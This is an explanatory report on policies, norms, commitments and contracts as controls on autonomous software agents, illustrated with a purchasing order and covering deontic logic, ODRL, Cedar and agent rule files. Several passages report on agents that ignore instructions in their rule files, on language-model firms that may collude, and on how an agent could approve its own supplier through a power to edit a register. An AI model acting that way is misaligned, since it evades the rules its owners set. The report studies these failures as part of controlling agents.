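# Norms, commitments and contracts as controls on autonomous software agents, and graded levels of agent autonomy

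## What policies, norms, commitments, contracts and autonomy mean for software agents

Policies, norms, commitments and contracts are four kinds of rule for controlling autonomous software agents. A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal on behalf of a person, a firm or another agent. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Autonomy levels are named grades that specify which decisions an agent takes and which a person keeps. A level means little without written rules for what an agent at that level may do and what it owes to others.

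Agents are useful because they decide things for themselves. A purchasing agent that waits for a manager's approval before every message saves the manager very little time. But the firm has to rely on the agent not to overspend, and the supplier has to know that its orders will be honoured. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system of four agents that an engineering team deployed in late 2025 with no stop conditions, budget limit or live cost monitoring. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop of exchanging clarifications for eleven days, and the team learned of it from a bill for $47,000.

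Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, describes a tension between autonomy and interdependence. Fully autonomous agents would merely coexist in a shared environment, and such a system "would exhibit no useful structure". Buying and selling, for example, only work if each side gives up some freedom to the other.

Autonomy here means the range of decisions an agent makes without another party's approval, so it depends on the party and the task. An agent might choose a supplier without its manager's approval but have no say over its own budget. (A later section compares theories and scales of autonomy, which differ a good deal.) *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) answers the objection that a program governed by rules is not autonomous by distinguishing two uses of rules. Early "reflex" agents followed rules such as "if this event occurs under this condition,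 take this action", so the designer had to specify every response in advance. Later designs used rules to set limits. Obligations specify what must hold, prohibitions specify what must not, and the agent acts at its own discretion within those limits. Adding a rule leaves the agent fewer options, but it still has to choose among them.

### The purchasing example

A firm gives its purchasing agent a budget of 10,000 euros a month. The agent orders 100 parts from a supplier's agent for 1,000 euros. Delivery is due in 10 days, and payment is due 5 days after the firm accepts the parts. Because different parties build and own the agents, neither firm can read or reprogram the other's. Researchers call this kind of arrangement an open system.

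Even an order this simple can run into several problems that agreeing on a price and a date does not solve. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order, in which a buyer wants 100 units and has 1,000 to spend. The supplier can promise only 90 and would rather not reveal its stock or its other customers' orders. Then a road closes, and the logistics firm may record a new delivery date while the buyer still measures lateness against the old one. Nobody has said how the change affects a payment that is not yet due.

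### Four ways to bind an agent

A policy is a rule that an agent's owner or host sets on what the agent may, must or must not do. It binds the agents under that party's control, so it suits systems with a single owner. In the example, the firm's policy is a budget that lets the agent place the order only if at least 1,000 euros of the month's 10,000 remain. The supplier does not need to know about the policy and has no right to object if the firm changes it.

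That privacy is a good reason to keep some things in policies and out of agreements. Singh gives the example of a merchant who commits to supply a certain cello string for payment. The merchant can set a policy on whether to send the oldest string in stock, the newest, or the one on the nearest rack. If the merchant promised the oldest string, the customer could not check, and the merchant would have to track the age of every item from then on. Any new merchant joining the trade on the same terms would have to build the same records.

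A norm is a rule of a group that obliges, permits or forbids its members to do something under stated conditions. The group or whoever runs it sets the norm, which binds every member, including members who have never dealt with each other. If the two agents met on an online marketplace, for example, a norm of that marketplace might oblige every seller to report a delay before the delivery date. The norm would apply to the sale of the 100 parts even if neither firm asked for it.

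Because members of a system can break its norms, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe norms as soft constraints and say that a system with norms must also monitor behaviour and respond to violations. How much a group can prevent depends on what it controls. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, considers a thirty-year ocean research project whose members share buoys, gliders and underwater vehicles. The project can block unauthorised use of the resources inside its own system. Researchers call this regimentation, which means enforcing a rule by making it impossible to break. But the project cannot stop a member from posting the data on an outside website, so it has to prohibit this and back the prohibition with a sanction, which is a consequence for a party that has broken a rule, such as expulsion.

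A commitment is narrower. One agent, the debtor, owes it to another, the creditor, to bring about a stated result if a condition becomes true. The debtor takes on the commitment through its own communication, and the commitment binds only the debtor, so it suits two agents that need to rely on each other for one thing. In the example, the purchasing agent is committed to the supplier's agent to pay 1,000 euros within 5 days if the firm accepts the parts. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the creditor is the merchant.

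A commitment is different from an intention. Singh illustrates this with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some passengers to miss the flight and compensates those it cannot seat if too many turn up. A commitment is a public relation between two parties, so an outsider can judge from what happens whether it was met, whatever the debtor privately intended. A firm waiting for parts can therefore establish that its supplier is late without knowing how the supplier's agent works.

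A contract is a set of commitments that the parties agree on together, with terms for payment, breach, changes and termination. It binds every party, so it suits two parties that exchange money and want remedies. A contract for the 100 parts would combine the supplier's commitment to deliver with the firm's commitment to pay, and specify what the firm may do if the parts haven't arrived by day 10 or only 80 arrive.

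Commitments and contracts also arise differently, at least in the accounts of Singh and of Wang and colleagues. For Singh, a commitment exists as soon as its debtor declares it, so a merchant's offer binds the merchant while the customer is still deciding. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, no firm is bound until each has confirmed the same version of the terms, and an agent's conversational "accept" creates no obligation by itself. The stricter rule seems right for contracts between firms, since an agent may say "accept" without the authority to spend the money.

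In practice a firm will use several of these at once, and its policies can govern which contracts its agent may enter. *On Meta-norms as Use Policies Constraining Contracts and Contract Requirements* (King, Dignum and van Riemsdijk) studies "use policies", which specify what a contract may impose on an agent and what it must impose on the other side. The purchasing firm could forbid its agent to sign any contract without a remedy for late delivery.

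In an older but similar scheme, *Autonomous agents with norms*, Dignum (1999) divides norms into private, contract and convention levels. Dignum models them with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and uses speech act theory, which treats utterances such as promises as actions, to explain how some norms arise. In this report's terms, policies are closest to the private level, commitments and contracts to the contract level, and marketplace norms to the convention level. The match is loose, partly because Dignum calls all three levels "norms".

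### The same words in other senses

The literature uses these words in conflicting ways, "policy" probably most of all. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a policy is the program's way of choosing actions, which this report calls a "decision rule". Researchers on the Semantic Web, who make web data readable by machines, use "policy" for almost any constraint on a system. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, try to reconcile the vocabularies. They assign norms to organisations, preferences to agents, and policies to things and services that do not act for themselves, such as a cold store for vaccines. Singh once called the rules of a society "social policies", but now prefers to call them norms and to keep "policies" for the decision making of a single agent or organisation. This report uses "policy" much as Singh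 now does, but adds that the agent's owner or host sets it.

The meaning of "contract" varies almost as much. Ye and Tan's agent contracts cap the computation, time and money an agent may use, and state what counts as success. Such a contract doesn't have to involve a second firm, so it is mostly a policy as the term is used here, even though Ye and Tan borrow from the economics of agreements between parties. Programmers also use "design by contract" to mean stating what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees. Singh describes the rules for all the roles in an organisation, taken together, as a multiparty contract, but here they would be called a set of norms.

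Some authors distinguish norms from commitments differently. Singh counts commitments as one of five types of norm, along with authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. Dang, Shrotri and Huhns, in *Distributed Coordination of an Agent Society*, instead treat an obligation or norm as a commitment without a clearly identifiable creditor. Under their definition, prompt notice of delays in the example is a commitment if the supplier owes it to the purchasing firm, but a norm if every seller owes it to the marketplace at large.

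A norm can also exist without a written rule. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines a norm as a regularity in a group's behaviour that members maintain by rewarding or punishing each other, and that could have been different in a similar group. Animals that all drink at the only water source don't meet this definition, because the landscape explains their behaviour. Driving on one side of the road is the textbook example of a regularity that could have been different. This definition is better for discovering which norms have emerged in a population of agents. But binding an agent in advance requires an explicit rule, so "norm" has that meaning here.

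### A short history

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) introduced contracts to the study of software agents. It describes a single distributed problem solver in which nodes with tasks negotiate with nodes that may be able to carry them out. The protocol was designed to find the right node for each task and was little concerned with enforcing promises between unfamiliar parties.

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings conjectured that every mechanism for coordinating agents reduces to two things: commitments, which are pledges agents make to one another, and conventions, which say when an agent should reconsider a pledge and how it should act toward the others if it drops one. Agents need commitments to plan around what the others will do, because no agent in a community of realistic size can know everything the others are doing. A central controller with the whole picture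 would swamp the communication links and disable everything else if it failed. Agents also need conventions because circumstances change. Jennings supported the conjecture by restating three well-known coordination techniques in these terms. This shows that the vocabulary is broad but not that systems built on it work better, though Jennings also reported good coordination, even in unpredictable conditions, from a system of this kind for managing electricity transport.

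Jennings, unlike Singh, looked for coordination in agents' mental states. Dancers who run to the same tree because the choreography calls for it are coordinating, while people who run there to escape a downpour are not, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from their movements alone. Singh wanted commitments to be public so that nobody would have to settle what an agent believes. Jennings was writing about communities whose members work toward common goals, where relying on mental states does little harm. Singh's sense of commitment is the usable one for the purchasing agent, because the firm cannot inspect the supplier's software.

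*Institutional AI* (2026) traces work on norms to the social laws that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1992, which are constraints that a designer imposes to prevent coordination failures while leaving agents some freedom. Research on normative multi-agent systems then represented norms explicitly, so that agents could reason about them and choose to break them. Boella and colleagues organised a symposium on the subject in April 2005. Designers of "electronic institutions" specified the roles and permitted messages but not the agents' internal workings. Little of this work reached industry, and as late as 2022 Kampik and colleagues judged industrial adoption of the field's programming tools to be in its infancy.

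Language models revived the subject in 2025 and 2026. The need to translate every norm into logic by hand had long been an obstacle, and *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents models that can reason about norms in plain language as a promising way around it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the classic systems, which aimed at behaviour that a designer could predict and verify mathematically, with language-model agents, which work from looser, contextual norms, some of which the model has already learned in training. *Institutional AI* applies the older ideas to simulated firms run by language models and examines whether public rules can stop them from colluding.

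Rules are much easier to write in plain language, but plain language does not make them precise. A language model will readily accept "deliver promptly" as a term of the order for 100 parts, but the two firms' agents may interpret it differently, and on day 11 someone has to decide whether the supplier is late.

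## Writing policies and norms that software can check

Marketplace rules such as "deliver promptly" and "report delays promptly" are too vague for software to check. A checkable rule has to specify whom it binds, what condition activates it, what it requires, permits or forbids, the deadline, and what happens after a violation.

### The parts of a rule

A checkable version might be: "If a seller has not handed an order to a carrier two days before the delivery date, the seller must send the buyer a new date by the end of the next day. A seller that fails to do so must take 2% off the price." This rule applies to every seller on the marketplace. The order of 100 parts is due on day 10, so the condition applies if the supplier still has the parts on day 8. The supplier then has until the end of day 9 to send a new date, or it must take 20 euros off the price.

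A carrier's receipt is easier to check than the more natural condition "if a seller expects to be late", because the buyer and the marketplace can both see the receipt, while only the seller's own software has access to what the seller expects. Many written rules are hard to check in the same way. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted 14,902 instructions from the files in which developers tell coding agents how to behave. About 59% were explicit and described something concrete to do, but only 44% also left evidence in the files that the agent produced. The 44% is an upper bound, since only 28% qualified in a hand-checked sample. For example, "Run the linter" (a program that looks for mistakes in code) is a clear instruction, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent followed it.

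It is easy to forget the deadline, but without one nobody can establish that a seller has broken an obligation, because the seller can always still meet it. Singh's template for norms has no separate slot for a deadline, only for a subject (whom the norm binds or empowers), an object (the other party), a context (the organisation in which the norm arises), an antecedent (the condition) and a consequent (the result). Whoever writes a norm has to include the deadline in the condition or the result, or set a time at which the norm ends. Singh judges a norm by how things stand when it ends, so a commitment counts as violated if its condition is true but its result is missing at that point.

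### The logic of obligation, and why breaches cause trouble

Deontic logic gives these rules a notation. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. (Some texts use other letters, such as OB, PE and IM in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*.) One operator is enough to define the others. *p* is forbidden if its absence is obligatory, so F*p* is O¬*p*, where ¬ means "not". It is permitted if its absence is not obligatory, so P*p* is ¬O¬*p*.

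The simplest widely used version, standard deontic logic, also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. This assumption, known as axiom D, looks harmless, but it causes trouble once a rule covers what to do after a breach. Suppose that *d* stands for "the supplier delivers by day 10" and *f* for "the supplier pays a late fee". The supplier is late, and four statements seem to be true:

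1. O*d*: the supplier ought to deliver on time.
2. O(*d* → ¬*f*): it ought to be that if the supplier delivers on time, it pays no late fee.
3. ¬*d* → O*f*: if the supplier does not deliver on time, it ought to pay the fee.
4. ¬*d*: the supplier does not deliver on time.

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from obligatory things is also obligatory, so statements 1 and 2 give O¬*f*, meaning the supplier ought not to pay the fee. Statements 3 and 4 give O*f*, meaning the supplier ought to pay it. Axiom D rules out this combination, so the four statements are inconsistent in this logic even though they are sensible.

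The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version with a broken promise and an apology, and shows why the simple fixes fail. Dropping axiom D doesn't help, because in this family of logics a single conflict between obligations makes every action both obligatory and forbidden. A checker built that way would report a violation whatever the supplier did. Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬*d* → *f*) removes the contradiction, but the new statement follows from O*d* alone. The same is true of "it ought to be that if the supplier is late, it burns down its warehouse", so the rewritten clause no longer sets any particular requirement about fees.

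Carmo and Jones proposed in 2002 to separate ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the supplier delivers on time and pays no fee, but once it has decided to be late, its actual obligation is to pay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, and that the two seem to differ only in when they are in force. That difference may be enough for software, but a program still needs the dates, with delivery owed up to day 10 and the fee owed from day 11.

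An obligation with a deadline can still become impossible to fulfil. The ODRL standard, a language for permissions and duties described later in this section, requires a party that misses a duty to fulfil both the original duty and the penalty. If the duty was to provide data by a fixed date, the party cannot do so once that date has passed. The standard therefore advises programmers to provide a way to relax the date. The obligation to deliver 100 parts needs the same relaxation. After day 10, the supplier can no longer deliver on time, so it owes the fee and a late delivery.

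### Singh's five kinds of norm

Obligation, permission and prohibition do not cover every norm a marketplace needs. Singh uses five kinds, all built on the same template.

| Kind | What it means | In the purchasing example | When it counts as violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject will bring about the result if the condition holds | The supplier will deliver 100 parts if the firm orders them | The condition held, but the result did not come about |
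| Authorisation | The subject may bring about the result if the condition holds | The agent may place an order if enough budget remains | The subject brought about the result without the condition |
| Prohibition | The subject must not bring about the result if the condition holds | The supplier must not show the firm's drawings to outsiders | The condition held and the subject did it anyway |
| Sanction | The object punishes the subject if the condition holds | The marketplace suspends a seller that hid a delay | Never |
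| Power | The subject can change the norms between parties by declaring it | The marketplace admits a seller by announcing it | An attempt to use the power fails |

A party that fails to impose a sanction does not violate it, so a firm that relies on the marketplace to suspend a dishonest seller has no grounds for complaint if the marketplace does not do so. To get a guarantee, the firm needs a commitment from the marketplace. Singh's template allows this because one norm can refer to the state of another. For example, the marketplace could commit to compensate the firm if the supplier violates its commitment to deliver.

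An agent can have the power to do something without being authorised to do it. In Singh's example, a system administrator has the power to admit people to a project by creating their accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. An account created without approval still makes its holder a member, although the project may later revoke the account and punish the administrator. Similarly, if a supplier may treat a purchasing agent's "I order" as an order, the agent has the power to bind the firm even to purchases that the firm never authorised.

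### Organisations as sets of roles

Singh developed this scheme for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, the research project whose members share underwater vehicles and sensors. The project expected thousands of participants, tens of thousands of physical resources and possibly millions of datasets. Members had been agreeing by telephone who could use what, which would not work at that scale. The project also could not define correct behaviour by reference to particular software, because almost all of the software would be obsolete within the project's thirty-year life.

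Singh therefore defines an organisation by its roles, and each role by three lists. Qualifications are what a participant needs to take on the role, privileges are what the role lets the participant do, and liabilities are what the participant must do in return. A schoolteacher who joins a summer camp as an educator must hold a teaching credential, gains access to the camp's datasets and the power to admit pupils, and has to answer pupils' requests for help. Each liability gives another party a privilege, so the educator's duty to help gives pupils the right to ask for it.

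In a group that shares instruments, an owner has the power to contribute an instrument, but may withdraw it only while nobody is using it. Singh uses authorisations for actions the system can block. For actions it cannot block, such as sharing an instrument with outsiders, Singh uses prohibitions, each with a sanction.

With roles, nobody has to negotiate every rule with every newcomer. A supplier that takes on the role of seller on the marketplace also accepts the duty to report delays. The organisation has a role too, so members can hold it to its obligations, such as keeping their data private.

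### Rules that create facts

A constitutive norm creates an institutional fact, while a regulative norm governs how parties behave. The duty to "pay within 5 days of acceptance" is regulative, but it depends on a constitutive norm that settles what counts as acceptance, which could be a signature at the loading dock, a message from the purchasing agent, or three days without a complaint. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) applies this distinction, taken from Boella and van der Torre, to a knowledge base that agents share. The rule that a contribution which passes review counts as validated knowledge is constitutive, and the rules on which agents may receive notice of it are regulative.

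Singh's powers are constitutive, since a declaration by the right party counts as a change in the norms. This can create a security risk. Suppose a supplier counts as approved once its name is in the firm's register. An agent with the power to edit the register could add any supplier and then buy from it without breaking the rule "buy only from approved suppliers". The firm should give that power to someone else.

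### When rules conflict

Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent two rules, "buy only from approved suppliers" and "never let stock run out". The rules as written don't contradict each other, and on most days the agent can follow both. But one day the firm has 40 parts left and uses 10 a day. The approved supplier needs 10 days to deliver, while an unapproved one needs 3. Stock will run out on day 4 unless the agent buys from the unapproved supplier, so it must break one of the rules. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this situation, because its axiom D rules out conflicting obligations.

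Lawyers traditionally settle such conflicts in three ways. A rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, a more specific rule over a more general one, and a later rule over an earlier one.

If the firm's board set the supplier rule and a warehouse manager set the stock rule, the supplier rule takes precedence by rank, and the agent must let the stock run out. Specificity doesn't settle the conflict, because one rule is about suppliers and the other about quantities, so neither covers a special case of the other. By recency, the newer rule takes precedence, but the order in which the firm wrote them could be an accident. A manager who adds a stock rule in March is probably not thinking about the supplier rule from January, and may not want to repeal it.

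The best solution is to write the exception in advance, such as "If stock will run out before any approved supplier can deliver, the agent may buy up to 10 days' supply from another supplier, with the manager's approval." This exception is more specific than the supplier rule, so specificity now settles the conflict. The firm could also make the conflict rarer by telling the agent to reorder when 100 parts are left, enough for the 10 days that delivery takes.

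Rank alone can also give the wrong answer. *Beyond Permit and Prohibit*, a position paper by Iype, a data scientist at the bank HSBC, considers a transfer of customer data abroad. European data protection law prohibits transfers to countries without adequate protection, while a company contract permits them if the customer consents. A contract should not override a statute, so a system that used only rank would apply the prohibition. But the law itself makes exceptions for consent, so the system would block lawful transfers.

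Separate organisations may have no common authority to do the ranking. Kampik and colleagues describe a patient registered at a clinic in one country who wants a vaccination in another. The two health systems follow different national policies, and someone has to combine the policies and resolve the inconsistencies before an agent can book an appointment. Some exceptions only come to light afterwards. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks a ban on publishing shared data to warn the press of a harmful algae bloom, and the project excuses the violation because it protected public health.

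### What ODRL, Cedar and rule files can express

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began as a way to describe what people may do with films, music and other digital content. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), published by the web standards body W3C, defines permissions, prohibitions and duties, each of which can have conditions such as a date or an amount. A duty can have a consequence if the party misses it, and a prohibition can have a remedy. ODRL also distinguishes an offer, which grants nothing, from an agreement between named parties. It can therefore express much of the purchasing order, including the obligation to pay 1,000 euros and a penalty for paying late. It cannot add a second penalty for ignoring the first, because the standard does not allow a consequence to have its own consequence.

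An ODRL policy has three settings for conflicts between permissions and prohibitions: permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or the conflict voids the entire policy, which is the default. Iype argues that none of them handles the data transfer correctly, and that ODRL has no way to rank rules by source, date or specificity. It also has no way to resolve a conflict between two duties, such as deleting data after 30 days and keeping it for 7 years for the tax office. Iype goes too far in claiming that the settings apply only when two rules name exactly the same action, since the standard's own example covers a permission to "use" a file and a prohibition on "printing" it. But the main criticism holds for the purchasing agent, because the stock rule is a duty and so none of the settings decides between it and the supplier rule.

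Firms often translate ODRL into another language to run it, and each translator adds its own way of resolving conflicts, so two firms could start from the same ODRL text and reach different decisions. W3C planned to present a charter for a new ODRL working group in October 2026.

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, is narrower. It answers one question: may this party perform this action on this resource? The firm's budget and supplier rules could look like this:

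```
permit (principal, action == Action::"placeOrder", resource)
when { context.price <= context.budgetLeft };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"placeOrder", resource)
unless { resource.supplier.approved };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. If the supplier rule forbids a purchase that the budget rule permits, Cedar therefore denies it, whatever order the firm wrote the rules in.

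Software can check a Cedar policy before anyone uses it, and *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains how. A schema lists the kinds of party, action and resource, and a validator rejects any rule that refers to something else. A second tool turns the policy into logical formulas and checks them against every possible request, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. If the policy allows something it should not, the tool produces an example. When the researchers deliberately removed the embargo rule from a music-sharing app, the tool found that the producer could download an embargoed track. The purchasing firm could check in the same way whether any request would let its agent buy from an unapproved supplier.

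However, Cedar cannot require an agent to act. If an agent never places an order, Cedar has no request to refuse, and the stock runs out. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that this makes it hard to write rules about the sequence of actions, such as "get a quote before buying". Even the budget rule works only if another system tracks spending and supplies the value of "budgetLeft".

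Rule files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are plain text that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. They can express anything a person can write, including both purchasing rules and the exception between them. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that such a file has no schema and no built-in confirmation that the agent followed it, so a developer without other tools may never notice a missed instruction. Even so, more than 40,000 open-source projects have adopted AGENTS.md, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories.

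### How well agents follow rule files

Voria and colleagues measured compliance most directly. They had a language model write a small program to check each instruction that left evidence, and ran the programs on real code changes by the coding agents GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied.

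Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never, so few instructions were near the average. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and about a quarter to just one. But among instructions that applied to at least five changes, 86% were still followed either always or never. Copilot's average of 66.0% was higher than Claude Code's 52.2%, and this difference also held under the stricter test.

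The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because when one of the researchers examined 94 of the checking programs, only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. Some turned an example from the file into a strict requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they were. Others reported compliance by default when they found nothing to check, which makes agents look more compliant. The split between "always" and "never" matters more for someone writing rules. If an agent ignores an instruction the first few times, the owner should probably reword it or enforce it some other way, such as with a runtime gate that checks each action before it runs.

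*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that McMillan found agents followed a rule file less well as a session went on, but that the file's structure made no difference to how well they followed it.

### How accurately models translate prose into formal rules

A firm could use a language model to translate its prose rules into a language like Cedar, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent to obey them. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 written requirements, each paired with a correct Cedar policy. A translation counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the paired policy. GPT-6-Luna got 66.0% right when it wrote the policy directly.

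The same model got 89.0% right with AutoCedar, which splits the job into steps. The model first restates each requirement as a small condition, which a person or another model approves or rejects. AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes the full policy, and Cedar's tools check it. If the check fails, the model receives feedback on whether to loosen or tighten the policy, usually with an example of a request the policy handled wrongly, and tries again.

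The gap was wider on real documents about course registration, conference management and health records, where the model also had to write the schema. AutoCedar decided 268 of 316 test requests correctly, and direct translation decided 109. The 200 requirements were probably easier because a model had written them from structured specifications, so they had fewer gaps and ambiguities than real documents.

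Results also depend heavily on what counts as correct. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) covers translation into a different format, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its translations matched human annotations exactly for only 30–64% of sentences, yet 95.7% of the 714 translations were faithful to their sentence. Exact matching understates accuracy because a sentence often has more than one correct formalisation.

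Blocking many actions doesn't show that the rules are accurate either. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar and replayed recorded runs against it. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked at least 94% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. These results show that the translation covered much of the policy, including rules that earlier researchers had not coded by hand. But the experiment did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under these rules, and the researchers warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

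Some mistakes pass every automatic check. In the music app of Vatsa and colleagues, "band members may download any track" could become a rule about anyone with the role "band member", which would let members of other bands download the album. Cedar's tools cannot detect this, because they check a policy only against the vocabulary they have. The Cedar rules for the purchasing agent above have the same flaw. They treat "approved" as a yes or no, so the agent could buy machine parts from a supplier that the firm approved only for office furniture.

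## Writing commitments between agents and following them to their end

Once the purchasing agent finds a supplier its policies allow, the two agents must agree on what each owes the other and when.

### The parts of a commitment

Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent comes true, the consequent will too. The supplier's offer in the purchasing example looks like this, with "Buyer" standing for the firm that owns the purchasing agent:

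C(Supplier, Buyer, *Buyer orders 100 parts*, *100 parts arrive within 10 days*)

If a debtor owes the result unconditionally, the antecedent is simply "true".

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) uses a slightly different form, which has no antecedent but includes the "context group", the group in which the commitment arises, such as the online marketplace. The group's rules apply to the commitment, and the group handles disputes between debtor and creditor. Later notation often omits the context group, even though it can change a commitment between two of its members.

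The consequent is a state of the world, so the debtor can choose how to bring it about. Singh also wants an outsider to be able to judge whether it holds. "Making the sky green" and "making the sky appear green to the creditor" are different commitments, and a debtor could satisfy one without the other. A supplier that commits to "parts that match the drawing" can show it complied by measuring the parts, but it would depend on the buyer's opinion if it had committed to "parts the buyer is happy with."

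Some commitments concern claims instead of actions. If the supplier's agent states that the parts are stainless steel, it makes what Singh calls a dialectical commitment and has to stand by the claim, whether or not it believes it. Other commitments require the debtor to keep something true over a period, for example by holding 50 spare parts in stock for a year. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023) formalise this kind in *Maintenance commitments*.

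### Operations and states

Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on a commitment.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | The debtor |
| Discharge | The result comes about and the commitment ends | The debtor, by bringing about the result |
| Cancel | The commitment ends without the result | The debtor |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes the result | The creditor or the context group |
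| Delegate | Another agent becomes a debtor | The new debtor or the context group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the context group |

An agent can perform most of these by sending a message, but discharging a commitment usually requires doing what was promised, such as a supplier delivering parts.

A commitment starts out conditional. It becomes detached when its antecedent comes true, and discharged when its consequent comes true. If the deadline for the antecedent passes first, the commitment expires and no one is at fault. If the commitment is detached but the consequent has not come true by its deadline, the debtor has violated it. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025), a programming model for agents, uses these events and calculates each of them from the messages that agents exchange.

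A supplier that withdraws its offer before anyone orders therefore still complies, and one that cancels after the order does not.

### The purchasing order, step by step

The order needs two commitments. In Cupid, the language that Azorus uses for commitments, they would look roughly like this, with time in days:

```
commitment DeliverCom Supplier to Buyer
  create offer
  detach order [, created DeliverCom + 1]
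  discharge delivery [, detached DeliverCom + 10]

commitment PayCom Buyer to Supplier
  create order
  detach acceptance
  discharge payment [, detached PayCom + 5]
    where "Amount >= Price"
```

The offer stays open for one day. The buyer's order detaches the supplier's commitment and creates the buyer's own. If everything goes well, the sequence is as follows.

| Day | Event | Commitment to deliver | Commitment to pay |
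|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier offers 100 parts for 1,000 euros | Conditional | Does not exist yet |
| 0 | The buyer orders | Detached, due by day 10 | Conditional |
| 9 | The parts arrive | Discharged | Conditional |
| 10 | The firm accepts the parts | Discharged | Detached, due by day 15 |
| 14 | The firm pays | Discharged | Discharged |

If the parts have not arrived when day 10 ends, the supplier has violated its commitment. The buyer owes nothing at that point, because it has not accepted any parts. If the buyer pays on day 9, before inspecting the parts, it has discharged its commitment early. Singh allows a commitment to be discharged before it is detached.

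The trace also shows that the buyer controls the condition that makes its own payment due, so it could leave the parts uninspected for a month without violating anything. The supplier should ask for another commitment, that the buyer will accept or reject the parts within, say, 3 days of delivery. Alternatively, the marketplace could have a constitutive norm that counts silence as acceptance.

Who has to move first also matters. In the example that Chopra and colleagues use for Azorus, the seller commits to ship if the buyer pays, and the buyer commits to pay if the seller ships. If each waits for the other, both commitments expire and neither party is at fault. The purchasing order avoids this because the supplier has to deliver once the buyer has committed to pay. Singh would write that kind of offer as one commitment inside another:

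C(Supplier, Buyer, C(Buyer, Supplier, *accept*, *pay*), *deliver*)

### If the supplier passes delivery to a carrier

Suppose the supplier hires a carrier on day 3. In the simplest arrangement, the carrier commits to the supplier that the parts will reach the buyer. The buyer has no claim on the carrier, and if the parts are late, the buyer still complains to the supplier.

Delegation gives the buyer a claim on the carrier. In the pattern that Chopra and Singh describe, the supplier sends the carrier an instruction, and the carrier creates its own commitment to the buyer. The supplier's original commitment stays in force, so on day 11 the buyer could hold either of them to the delivery. To get out of the deal, the supplier must also send the buyer a cancellation, which leaves the buyer with a claim only on a carrier it didn't choose.

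(The accounts differ on who delegates. In Singh's 1999 paper it is the new debtor or the context group, and the role of debtor moves across. In the 2009 paper the old debtor starts the process and remains committed.)

The pattern doesn't require the buyer's consent, so a buyer that cares who delivers should settle this in the contract. The buyer still owes the supplier 1,000 euros, unless the supplier assigns its claim to the carrier.

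### Why a commitment is not an intention

Many researchers who began studying groups of agents in the 1980s tried to define commitments in terms of mental states. On this view, the supplier is committed to deliver if both agents intend the delivery and hold a "mutual belief" about it. Two agents hold a mutual belief when each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

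Singh thinks this gets ordinary promises wrong. If a trustworthy friend promises a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, the friend has broken the promise, even if the intention was sincere and the cause was an emergency. Mutual beliefs are also fragile. If the buyer doubts, even at the hundredth level of "she believes that he believes", that the other side still expects the parts, the mutual belief is gone, but the supplier still owes the delivery.

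Agents on a network generally can't create a mutual belief by exchanging messages. The supplier doesn't know whether its offer arrived until the buyer confirms it, the buyer doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same uncertainty.

If a commitment were an intention, a late supplier could also claim that its software never intended to deliver by day 10. The purchasing firm couldn't check this claim because it can't inspect the software.

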